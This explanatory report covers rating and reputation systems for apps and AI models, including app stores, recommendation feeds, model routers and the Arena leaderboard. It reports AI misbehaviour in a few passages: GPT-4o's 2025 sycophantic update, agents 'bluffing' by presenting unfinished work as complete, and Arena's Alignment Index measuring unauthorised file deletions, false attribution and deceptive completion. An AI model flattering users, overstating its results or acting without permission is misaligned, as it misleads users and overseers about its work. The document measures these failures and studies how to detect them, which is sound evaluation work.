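In April, Gruber (2026) argued on the technology blog Daring Fireball that Apple should forbid these prompts. He quotes the developer Terry Godier, who says that the scores have come to measure "review prompt execution" more than the quality of apps. Godier adds that a four-star rating lowers the average of any app above 4.0, even when the review with it calls the app a favourite. Gruber would replace stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which would remove this confusion. He acknowledges that developers would still choose whom to ask and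 when.

Without prompts, however, fewer people would rate, and those who did might have unusually strong opinions. A new version would also spend longer without a reliable score. In Leyden's data, apps had no visible rating in 30% of weekly observations before the 2017 change and in 7% afterwards.

Developers can also buy ratings. Apple accepts ratings only from people who downloaded the app through its store, and Google generally holds new ones for about 24 hours while it checks for suspicious activity. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* describes research which found that manipulated reviews raised an app's ranking at first but began to hurt it after about a month, as platforms removed them. Removing them all could take six months. A few fake ratings distort a score most just after a reset, when there are very few honest ones to offset them.

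### Stores for AI apps

The ordinary app stores apply the same rules to AI apps as to other apps. In June 2026, the App Store's *ChatGPT* page showed a single score of 4.8 from 8.3 million ratings, and described the latest update only as "Bug fixes and small improvements". About 307,000 additional two-star ratings would lower that score to 4.7. The store would not record a silent change to the models behind the app, because there would be no app update.

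Some evidence suggests that scores for AI apps lag behind current opinion. In April 2026, the technology site Apfelpatient reported on a comparison of 114 apps, each with at least 30 recent reviews. For 51% of them, recent ratings averaged more than a star below the overall score, and the gap was especially noticeable among AI apps. Part of the gap may arise because satisfied users tap a star when prompted, while annoyed users write reviews.

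OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which users have added instructions and tools. In early 2024, OpenAI introduced ratings of one to five stars and profiles showing each builder's average rating and number of conversations, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates GPT Store with ratings and expanded builder profiles*. Builders edit a GPT in place and can restore earlier versions from its version history. OpenAI doesn't appear to tie ratings to particular versions, so a builder could apparently rewrite a GPT's instructions completely and keep its rating.

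ChatGPT also has a directory of apps made by outside developers. OpenAI opened it to submissions in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*) and reviews each app before publishing it. In a 2026 thread on the company's developer forum, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, one developer asked for ratings from all users and some guaranteed traffic for new apps. A participant who appeared to work for OpenAI replied that the listings were "fairly manual". The participant liked the suggestions but could not give a date for them.

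In September 2026, OpenAI announced "plugin extensions", which are full apps inside ChatGPT. Users can find them in a directory, and *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also recommend them automatically during conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the potential audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Previously, being listed was not enough to reach that audience. One developer in the forum thread reported one or two users a day, and another reported none.

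## Recommendation feeds: when the ranking decides what gets rated

ChatGPT recommends apps during conversations, which brings them users, some of whom rate them, so an app it never recommends may get no users or ratings. Recommendation feeds, such as the home pages of YouTube and TikTok, have the same effect on every item they rank. They can revise a score within hours, much sooner than PageRank or an app store could, but they collect new evidence only about the items they show.

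### From candidates to a ranking

A typical feed repeats five steps:

1. It gathers candidates. Simple rules cut millions of posts to a few hundred, for example by picking posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked.
2. It predicts reactions. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will click, share or hide each candidate.
3. It orders the candidates by a weighted sum of those predictions.
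4. It records what the user does with the posts that appear on the screen.
5. It retrains the model on those records, and the next ranking uses the result.

The company that runs the feed chooses the weight of each user action. Suppose a click counts for 1 point, a share for 5 and a hide for −20. If a post has a 10% chance of being clicked, a 1% chance of being shared and a 0.1% chance of being hidden, its score is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. Another post has a 14% chance of being clicked, but a 0.2% chance of being shared and a 0.5% chance of being hidden, so its score is only 0.14 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.05.

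The records from step 4 cover only what the user saw. A post in position 400 gets no clicks because nobody scrolled that far, so the records don't show whether people would have liked it. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists recommendation and online advertising among the established uses of methods that learn from this kind of feedback.

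The result is an exposure loop, which affects agents as well as posts. Suppose a service's records put Agent P's success rate at 90% and Agent Q's at 80%, while the true rates are 85% and 95%. The service sends every job to P. After a few hundred jobs, P's score falls to about 85%, which is still above Q's 80%, so Q gets no work and its score stays wrong. Sending jobs to the top-scoring agent corrects scores that are too high but can leave scores that are too low uncorrected indefinitely. The same thing happens if Q's 80% was accurate when the service tested it and Q later improved.

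### Search engines and hit songs

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for this loop on the web by downloading 154 websites twice, seven months apart. Of the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies, the 20% with the most incoming links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none.

Good pages would attract more links even without search engines, so Cho and Roy compared two mathematical models. In both, a page's popularity is the share of people who know about it multiplied by the share of them who like it. In the first model, people find pages by following links, and visits are proportional to popularity. In the second, they find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. Data on clicks and PageRank scores suggested that visits would then grow with popularity raised to the power 9/4.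 A page nine times as popular as another gets nine times the visits in the first model and 140 times in the second.

A new page that everyone would like took 66 times as long to become popular in the second model. The model is an extreme case because it has one search engine that always returns the same list. Real people also follow links and search for many different things.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the loop on people. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the participants were recruited from a site for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned 20% of them to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier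 participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people influencing one another.

The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, with 7,149 people, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, with 7,192, the eight worlds listed songs by number of downloads, as a popularity-based feed would. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group, and a song's success varied more between worlds than chance would explain. Both effects were larger when songs were ranked by popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

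Comparisons between the two versions are less reliable than comparisons between groups, because the versions ran one after the other with different layouts and participants. Women and girls made up 36% of the first set of participants and 74% of the second, though the researchers doubt that this difference mattered much. A song's position probably did matter, since at least half of the participants listened to at most one song.

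In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt (2019) argues that popularity usually moves back towards quality. If 95% of early choices went to the worse of two options, that option keeps its share only if at least 95% of later people choose it too, and social pressure is seldom that strong. In Music Lab, popularity did match quality more closely over time. When songs appeared in random order, the average correlation between the two across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second, close to the value of about 0.79 that the independent group's own choices would have given. The correction was less complete when songs were sorted by popularity, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.66 against a possible 0.75.

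Salganik and Watts later ran a similar experiment with 12,207 participants. In two of its worlds, they reversed the popularity order after a start-up period, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. According to *Leading the Herd Astray*, the false popularity became real for most songs. But van de Rijt reanalyzed the data and found that wherever the false numbers had put a worse song ahead of a better one, the worse song's lead shrank during the experiment.

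Van de Rijt points out that this recovery depends on people being able to reach the unpopular option. The Music Lab page listed all 48 songs, even if some were at the bottom. If a feed hides the better option completely, people can choose only the worse one, so its lead never shrinks.

### Exploration and what it costs

Exploration means deliberately showing items whose quality is uncertain, even when others score higher. EigenTrust did this by choosing a peer with a score of zero 10% of the time. Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed partly randomising search results in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, because popularity is a very weak guide to the quality of new pages.

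Suppose a service handles 1,000 calls a day, and its leading agent succeeds on 90% of them. Ten lower-ranked agents succeed 60% of the time, each with a record of 240 successes in 400 calls. Then an update raises one of the ten to 95%. If the service spreads 5% of its calls evenly over the ten, each gets 5 a day. After 8 days the improved agent has handled 40 calls and should have succeeded on about 38. An agent still at 60% would have less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on 34 or more.

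Those trials achieve little if the service adds them to the old record at full weight, because the combined record of 278 successes in 440 jobs is only 63%. The improved agent would need 2,400 trials, or 480 days, to match the leader's 90%. The service therefore needs to reset or decay the old record as well as explore.

In this example, exploration causes users about 13 extra failures a day, or 106 over the eight days. If the service then makes the improved agent its leader, it avoids nearly 48 failures a day on the other 950 calls and offsets the extra failures in a little over two days. But in many weeks no agent will have improved, and the people whose jobs fail may not be the ones who benefit later. A service can limit the harm by exploring on jobs that someone will check anyway. It can also run a second agent on the same job and use only the leader's answer, which costs more money but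 doesn't reduce accuracy.

Testing also takes longer when there are more agents. With 1,000 lower-ranked agents, giving each one 40 trials at 50 calls a day would take 800 days, and many would have changed again by then.

If quality never changed, the service could explore heavily at first and then almost stop. One standard method, called UCB (upper confidence bound), does this by ranking each option on its average result plus a bonus for uncertainty:

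average + *β* × √(ln *t* / *n*).

Here *t* is the number of calls so far, *n* is the number that went to this agent, and *β* sets how much to explore. With *β* at 0.5, an agent with a 60% average and 400 trials needs a bonus of 0.3 to match a leader at 90%. That would take about 10⁶² calls, even if the leader had no bonus. In practice the service would never try the agent again, so it would never discover that the agent had improved.

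*Ballad* (2026), a paper on choosing among language models during an automated search for better algorithms, describes a version of UCB that counts only the most recent calls. Any model with no trial in that window must get one, so exploration never stops. With a window of 30,000 calls, the 60% agent would get a little under 30 trials per window. A rule that excludes low-rated agents altogether removes this guarantee of continued trials. In a routing experiment with the rating service Cairn, a strict filter prevented changes from being detected.

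### Routers that choose AI models

A model router is software that chooses which AI model should answer each request, usually to save money on easy ones. Only some routers keep learning after release. Developers train *OrcaRouter* (2026) on data that include every model's result, then either freeze it or let it keep learning from the results of the models it picks.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested what happens to a learning router when a model changes without notice. The router chose among three models, the most expensive of which cost about 530 times as much as the cheapest, and had to keep its average spending under a limit. It halved the weight of old results about every 230 requests. The test was a simulation in which another AI model had already scored all the answers, but the router saw only the score for the answer from the model it chose.

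After 608 requests, Taberner-Miller lowered the scores of one model, Mistral-Large, by about 18% without changing its price. At a moderate spending limit, the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50%. Its scores returned to normal after another 608 requests, but its share rose only to 54% by the end of the test. An exposure loop would produce this kind of asymmetry, although the spending limit also affected the router's choices. With a looser limit, answer quality recovered fully.

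The router sent each new model 20 requests regardless of its score. It adopted a good, inexpensive model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and rejected a bad one every time. About 1% of requests in that phase went to exploration. This would be harder in a real service, because users rate only some answers and may rate them much later.

Past results can also help when the router is a language model. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose models for 2,919 coding tasks, and its choices improved significantly when it received statistics on the models' earlier performance. The paper concludes that the router mainly lacked information, and recommends running the code the chosen model writes and recording whether it worked.

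*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions. None did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The routers hardly responded to a question's difficulty, and many spread requests over models that were worse value than the best two. Even a router given each question's difficulty in advance would have gained at most one percentage point from having more than two models. For single questions like these, a service may gain more from keeping its shortlist current than from matching each request to a model. The study did not test long tasks that require tools.

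### Ranking models by use

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) orders the models by how many tokens, or short pieces of text, they read and write. The company says its rankings "measure adoption, not quality".

In mid-September 2026, none of the ten most-used models was among the ten with the highest benchmark scores on the same page. Price probably explains much of the difference between the two lists. Several of the popular models had "Flash" in their names, a label companies usually give to fast, inexpensive versions, and one was free.

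Ranking models by tokens also favors those that use more tokens per job. If one model does 1,000 jobs with 2,000 tokens each and another does 600 with 5,000 each, the second ranks higher despite doing fewer jobs. OpenRouter separately reports shares of requests, which avoids this problem. In the week of October 19, DeepSeek's models received 26.5% of requests and Anthropic's received 5.5%. But neither measure includes customers who buy directly from a model's developer.

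Usage responds quickly to new versions. In late October, the latest release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the weekly ranking with 35.4 trillion tokens, while use of the previous release fell by 41%. These figures are good evidence that traffic moved, but they only weakly suggest that the new version was better. The ranking may also reinforce itself if developers choose from the top of it. OpenRouter's list of trending models offsets this a little by putting up to five new models first. An older model that has just improved gets no such help until its use starts to grow.

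### When users like the wrong thing

A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot's developer can use people's reactions to change what the model writes. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

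The usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on most of OpenAI's own tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

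More exploration would not have prevented this. The A/B tests had shown the new version to real users. Their reactions may have accurately measured what they liked in the moment, but that was a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them. A reputation system that rated models only by thumbs-up would probably have raised GPT-4o's score after the update.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to tell users about smaller updates. It had not proactively announced this one, because it expected the change to be subtle.

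## Arena: ranking AI models by votes and by their work in real sessions

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. It shows the same person answers from two different models, often from rival companies, whereas OpenAI's A/B tests compared how two groups of users reacted to two versions of one model. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, with academic sponsors, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and took its present name in January 2026. Arena (2026) reported in June that more than 10 million people used the site each month and that users had cast over 82 million votes.

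Arena calls each comparison a battle. A user types a prompt, receives two unlabelled answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Only then does the user learn which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a company's fame from influencing the vote. Users could get around this by asking the models who they are, so Arena discards conversations in which they ask. These account for less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena also limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and excludes users whose voting looks arbitrary.

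### From votes to scores

A win rate alone is a poor score because it depends on the opponents. Winning 60% of battles against weak models may be less impressive than winning half against strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that infers strengths from the results of pairwise contests. If model A's score is *D* points higher than model B's, the predicted probability that A wins a vote between them is

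1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%. The 400 only sets the scale, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This also ranks models that have never been in a battle against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of their battles. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change them.

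Popular models take part in more battles, so since July 2025 Arena has adjusted this basic fit by giving less weight to each battle of a common kind. In May 2026, Arena began to include votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias so that these advantages don't count towards the models' scores.

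Every score has a margin of error. At the 95% confidence level, 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength determine a model's score to within about 22 points, and 10,000 votes to within about 7. LMArena explains that the site used to show only the best rank consistent with these margins, which favored new models because they had few votes. A new model with a margin of 22 points could share first place with a leader 25 points ahead. Since November 2025, the site has shown each model's rank by score, along with the best and worst ranks it could plausibly have.

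### One score for two versions

The basic Bradley-Terry fit ignores when people voted. Suppose a model wins 64% of 5,000 votes against average opponents, which puts it 100 points above them. Its developer then changes the model but keeps the name, and it wins only 50% of the next 5,000, which puts the new version level with its opponents. The pooled win rate is 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 49 points and is wrong for both versions.

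The margin of error does not reveal the problem, because it reflects only chance variation in who votes and assumes that the model stayed the same throughout. With 10,000 votes, the margin would be about 7 points, so the published range would run from 42 to 56 and exclude both correct scores. More votes would correct the score slowly. The weaker version would need about 38,700 more to bring the lead down to 10 points.

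The error can also spread to other models. If a new model joined after the change, was compared only with this one and won half of the battles, the fit would give it the same 49-point lead, although it is no better than average.

Arena avoids much of this by giving each announced version its own entry and votes, which in effect resets the record. But if a model changes without Arena knowing, new votes go into the old entry.

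### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Arena's ranking included "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a model that was not available to the public. Meta had just released a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. After users raised questions, Arena issued a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), saying Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

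Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge the answers themselves. It also added a separate entry for the version that Meta had released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and changed its policy on what developers must disclose.

The problem was that two models had similar names, so readers could easily apply one's score to the other, not that a model had changed after earning its score. The votes may have fairly measured which answers people preferred, but they were evidence only about the experimental version. As with the GPT-4o update, tuning a model to win approval doesn't necessarily make it more useful.

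### Private tests and selective publication

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied how models reached the ranking. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under code names, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

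"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many private variants at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. The paper argues that choosing the best score from many tests inflates the ranking even if the variants are equally good.

If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each receives 1,000 votes, their measured scores will still differ by chance. By a rough calculation, the highest will on average be about 22 points too high. That is as large as the margin of error for a single model, and it always favours the company that ran the tests.

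Arena replied that this advantage is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new people vote. The calculation above gives about 14 points if each of 50 equal variants receives 3,000 votes, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena also objected to a simulation in which private testing appeared to add more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores.

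The researchers had also tested the effect on the real site by submitting identical copies of a model. Arena pointed out that two scores they cited, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping margins of error. The overlap is consistent with the copies being equally strong, which nobody disputed. But a company allowed to choose which score to publish would still gain 15 points by choosing the higher one.

The two sides disagree more deeply about variants that really differ. If voters prefer one of the 27 to the rest, choosing it produces a gain that does not fade with more votes. Arena considers this a service because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will select for whatever wins votes on Arena. Which description fits better depends on how closely votes track usefulness, which the ranking alone does not measure.

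Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. It added that large companies submitted more models because they developed more.

### Unequal data and retired models

Companies also receive data from battles, including real users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group.

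Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of the difference arose because the lower figure covered only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the researchers' own estimate is 38.6%, close to Arena's. Arena agreed that it showed the best models more often and said it did so to give users a better experience.

The researchers tested whether Arena data helped by training models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that an AI judges the answers. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many points a company's model would gain from human votes.

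The study found that Arena had retired 205 models without notice, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

Retiring a model stops new votes about it, but the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks it against models added later. Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in slides for the NeurIPS conference why this can distort the ranking. Suppose A beat B in 64% of battles when most users wanted casual conversation, and Arena then retired A. Users later turn to programming, and B and a new model, C, each win half of the battles between them. The fit places A 100 points above C, although nobody has seen A's answers to the new kind of prompt. If retirements leave two groups of models with few or no battles connecting them, the fit has little basis for ranking one group against the other.

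Arena's weighting corrects for some pairs of models meeting more often than others, but it can't replace the missing battles between A and C or show how A would have done on programming.

### The rules in 2026

Arena adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. It now publishes a list of retired models, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets out when a model can have a score. Arena lists a public model after its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. A developer cannot stop the testing of its public model once it has begun.

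If some of a model's votes came from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but does not specify the number of votes.

A company can also have Arena publish a model's score shortly before release. The company must let people use the model on Arena, publicly promise to release it within two weeks, and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs from the one tested, or if the company withdraws access within 30 days, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version.

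These rules address what went wrong with Llama 4 Maverick, if someone notices that the released model differs from the tested one. They do less about later changes. A developer must confirm that the model it releases matches the one Arena tested, but the policy does not require it to confirm a month later that the same model is still running under that name. The 30-day rule only requires the model to stay available.

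Arena did not adopt the researchers' main proposal, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. The researchers also suggested limiting each company to testing three variants at a time. Companies can still test several variants in private, receive the results, and withdraw any variants they don't want.

Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies whose models it ranks. It has sold evaluations to them and to other businesses since September 2025, and in June 2026 its annualized sales were $100 million. To let outsiders check its work, Arena has released its ranking software and some of its data. Anyone can recalculate scores from the published votes, but not from the votes it keeps private.

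### What an entry names, and when its votes start again

Arena's entry names have become longer as the company has separated things that used to share a score. For example, "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-20261017 (Max)" includes a release date and a reasoning level, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. "gpt-5.4-high (codex-harness)" also includes the harness, here the one from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Arena has also listed copies of one image model separately because different companies hosted them.

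A model's reasoning level can affect its score more than a new version does. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking of agents that write software, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels. It scored 1,380 at "Max", with a median cost of $8.60 per task, and 1,315 at "High", with a median cost of $4.71. A single score for Opus 5.5 would hide this 65-point difference, which is larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's 34-point lead over GPT-6 Astra when both ran at "Max".

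In September, Arena (2026) reported on tests of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, which found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

More precise names help only if each name keeps referring to the same model. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who recorded a score for "grok-imagine-image" in February would find a different model under that name a few weeks later.

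Arena can also keep a model's entry but discard some of its votes. It added claude-fable-5, an Anthropic model, to most of its rankings on June 10, 2026. On July 12, it recalculated the model's scores for coding, images, documents and search using only votes from July 1 onwards. This was a partial reset like the ones in Apple's store, except that Arena announced it rather than the developer.

Arena gave no reason for the reset in its changelog. The model might have changed around July 1, or there might have been a fault in how Arena ran it or recorded the votes. If the model changed, the experience of anyone who used it in June is out of date too. In that case, its score in the Text Arena, the general chat ranking, may still mix two versions, because that ranking was not among the four that Arena recalculated.

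Each reset brings back the cold start problem. In July, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which immediately estimates a model's score and acts much like a prior while human votes accumulate.

### Agent Arena: scoring behaviour in real sessions

A vote between two answers works well for a question that takes a minute to read. It is less practical for an agent that spends half an hour building a website, because the user would have to follow two long jobs and check both results. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which gives each job to one model and scores what happens.

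A user opens Agent Mode and describes a task. Arena randomly picks a model as the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, and never reveals its name. The agent can search the web, write files and run commands. In one week before the launch, users gave Agent Mode 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code. The agent used at least one tool in about three-quarters of the sessions.

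Arena began with five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise or complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further attempts the agent needed after a mistake in a bash command, which is a typed instruction to the computer.
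- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

For each signal, a model's score is its effect compared with the average model:

effect of model *m* = average result with *m* − average result across all models.

The random choice should give each model a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, so a difference in results is evidence of a difference between the models. When customers choose their own agents, one agent may get harder jobs than another, as Agent B might have done with its invoices. Low-scoring models also keep getting work under random choice, which avoids the exposure loop.

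The random choice has one exception. If a response seems likely to fail and break the session, the system may switch to another model (Arena, 2026). The session's outcome then depends partly on the replacement.

Agent Arena also uses decay, giving recent sessions more weight to deal with shifts such as the arrival of new models. This also makes the scores respond faster when an existing model changes. Arena's description of the method doesn't give the decay rate. If the half-life were 30 days and a model with a long record suddenly became worse, its score would move halfway to the new level in 30 days of steady traffic and seven-eighths of the way in 90.

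### When a score moves and the model doesn't

A model's score in Agent Arena can change because the set of competing models changes. Suppose three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks. The average is 70%, so their scores are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins and completes 90%, the average rises to 75% and the original three drop to +5, −5 and −15, although each still completes the same share of its tasks. Their order hasn't changed, but a customer who required a score of at least zero would now reject the model that completes 70%.

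Changes to the signals can change the ranking too. Until September 30, Steerability measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so a model that made few mistakes got no credit for the turns it handled correctly. Arena now judges every turn it can, and penalises repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves at once.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
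| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Turns that needed correction | 2 | 20 |
| Mistakes fixed after correction | 1 | 15 |
| Score from corrections only | 50% | 75% |
| Share of turns right the first time | 98% | 80% |

Y wins under the old approach because it makes more mistakes and fixes most of them. X wins when correct turns count.

Bash Recovery had a similar fault. It covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit for it. It also counted the next successful command as a recovery, even if that command was unrelated to the error. On October 12, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, and reported that many models' scores had shifted.

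Both new definitions seem better than the old ones, and Arena announced them. But someone who saw a model fall in the ranking in mid-October could easily have concluded that its developer had made it worse. Arena promised to release backfilled scores, which apply the new definitions to earlier sessions. Readers could then compare September with October under the same definitions, and any remaining difference would come from the sessions.

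The new bash score also relies on an AI judge to decide whether a command failed and whether the agent was at fault. The previous rules had mistaken correct tests and empty searches for failures, so a judge that can consider a command's purpose should be more accurate. However, Arena found in a separate study that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. This bias may be much smaller here, because whether a command failed is a more factual question than which answer is better.

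By November 18, the overall agent score was an equally weighted average of four signals. Confirmed Success had become Task Completion, and the score no longer included Tool Hallucination, so a model no longer lost points directly for inventing tools.

### The Alignment Index

Most of these signals depend on what the user notices. If an agent falsely reports that it has tested a program, a trusting user may click "approve", which raises the model's Task Completion score. When Arena studied its early sessions, it found that agents usually covered every part of a request but sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it called "bluffing".

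On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking, the Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of such failures. An unauthorised action, such as deleting files without permission, goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. False attribution means claiming that the user said or did something that the evidence contradicts. Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is finished when it isn't.

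The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

A company choosing an agent to handle payments may care more about this index than about the coding scores. The main agent ranking excludes the three failures, so a model could rank highly there and still do poorly on alignment.

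Models are hard to rank, however, on the rare failures that a cautious buyer most wants to know about. The first edition averaged about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model deleted files without permission in three of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 per thousand sessions. Two models whose true rates differed by a factor of five might therefore be ranked in the wrong order. Decay or a reset after each update would leave even fewer sessions to count.

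## Hosted models: one name, changing behaviour

Customers know a hosted model only by its name and its answers. When Arena rescored claude-fable-5 in July, outsiders could not tell whether the model had changed or Arena had corrected its own fault. Researchers can now detect many unannounced changes for less than a dollar a year per model, but finding out whether a change made the answers worse costs far more.

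### The prime-number test

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered "No". GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

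Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%. They then tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Even when a model wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the possible divisors without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that the update had changed only which answer GPT-4 usually guessed.

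Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. Always answering "Yes" would score 50% on that mixture, so the March version must have told some primes and composites apart. Narayanan and Kapoor may have seen less of this ability because they left out composites with a factor below 30. They were right that the original figures greatly exaggerated the fall, but accuracy still fell on the revised test.

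The reply also distinguishes capability from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do if given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, models acquire their capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, and developers then regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper further training.

Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version put extra quotation marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. But they agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product just as a lost capability can.

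Suppose Agent B starts writing invoice totals as "€1,200.00" instead of "1200", and a customer's accounting program rejects them. B reads invoices as well as before, but its acceptance rate falls sharply. Adding one line to the customer's instructions might fix the problem. Ratings reflect behaviour under the prompts that customers use, so a lower score can be accurate for those customers without showing that the model has lost any ability.

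### What a model name covers

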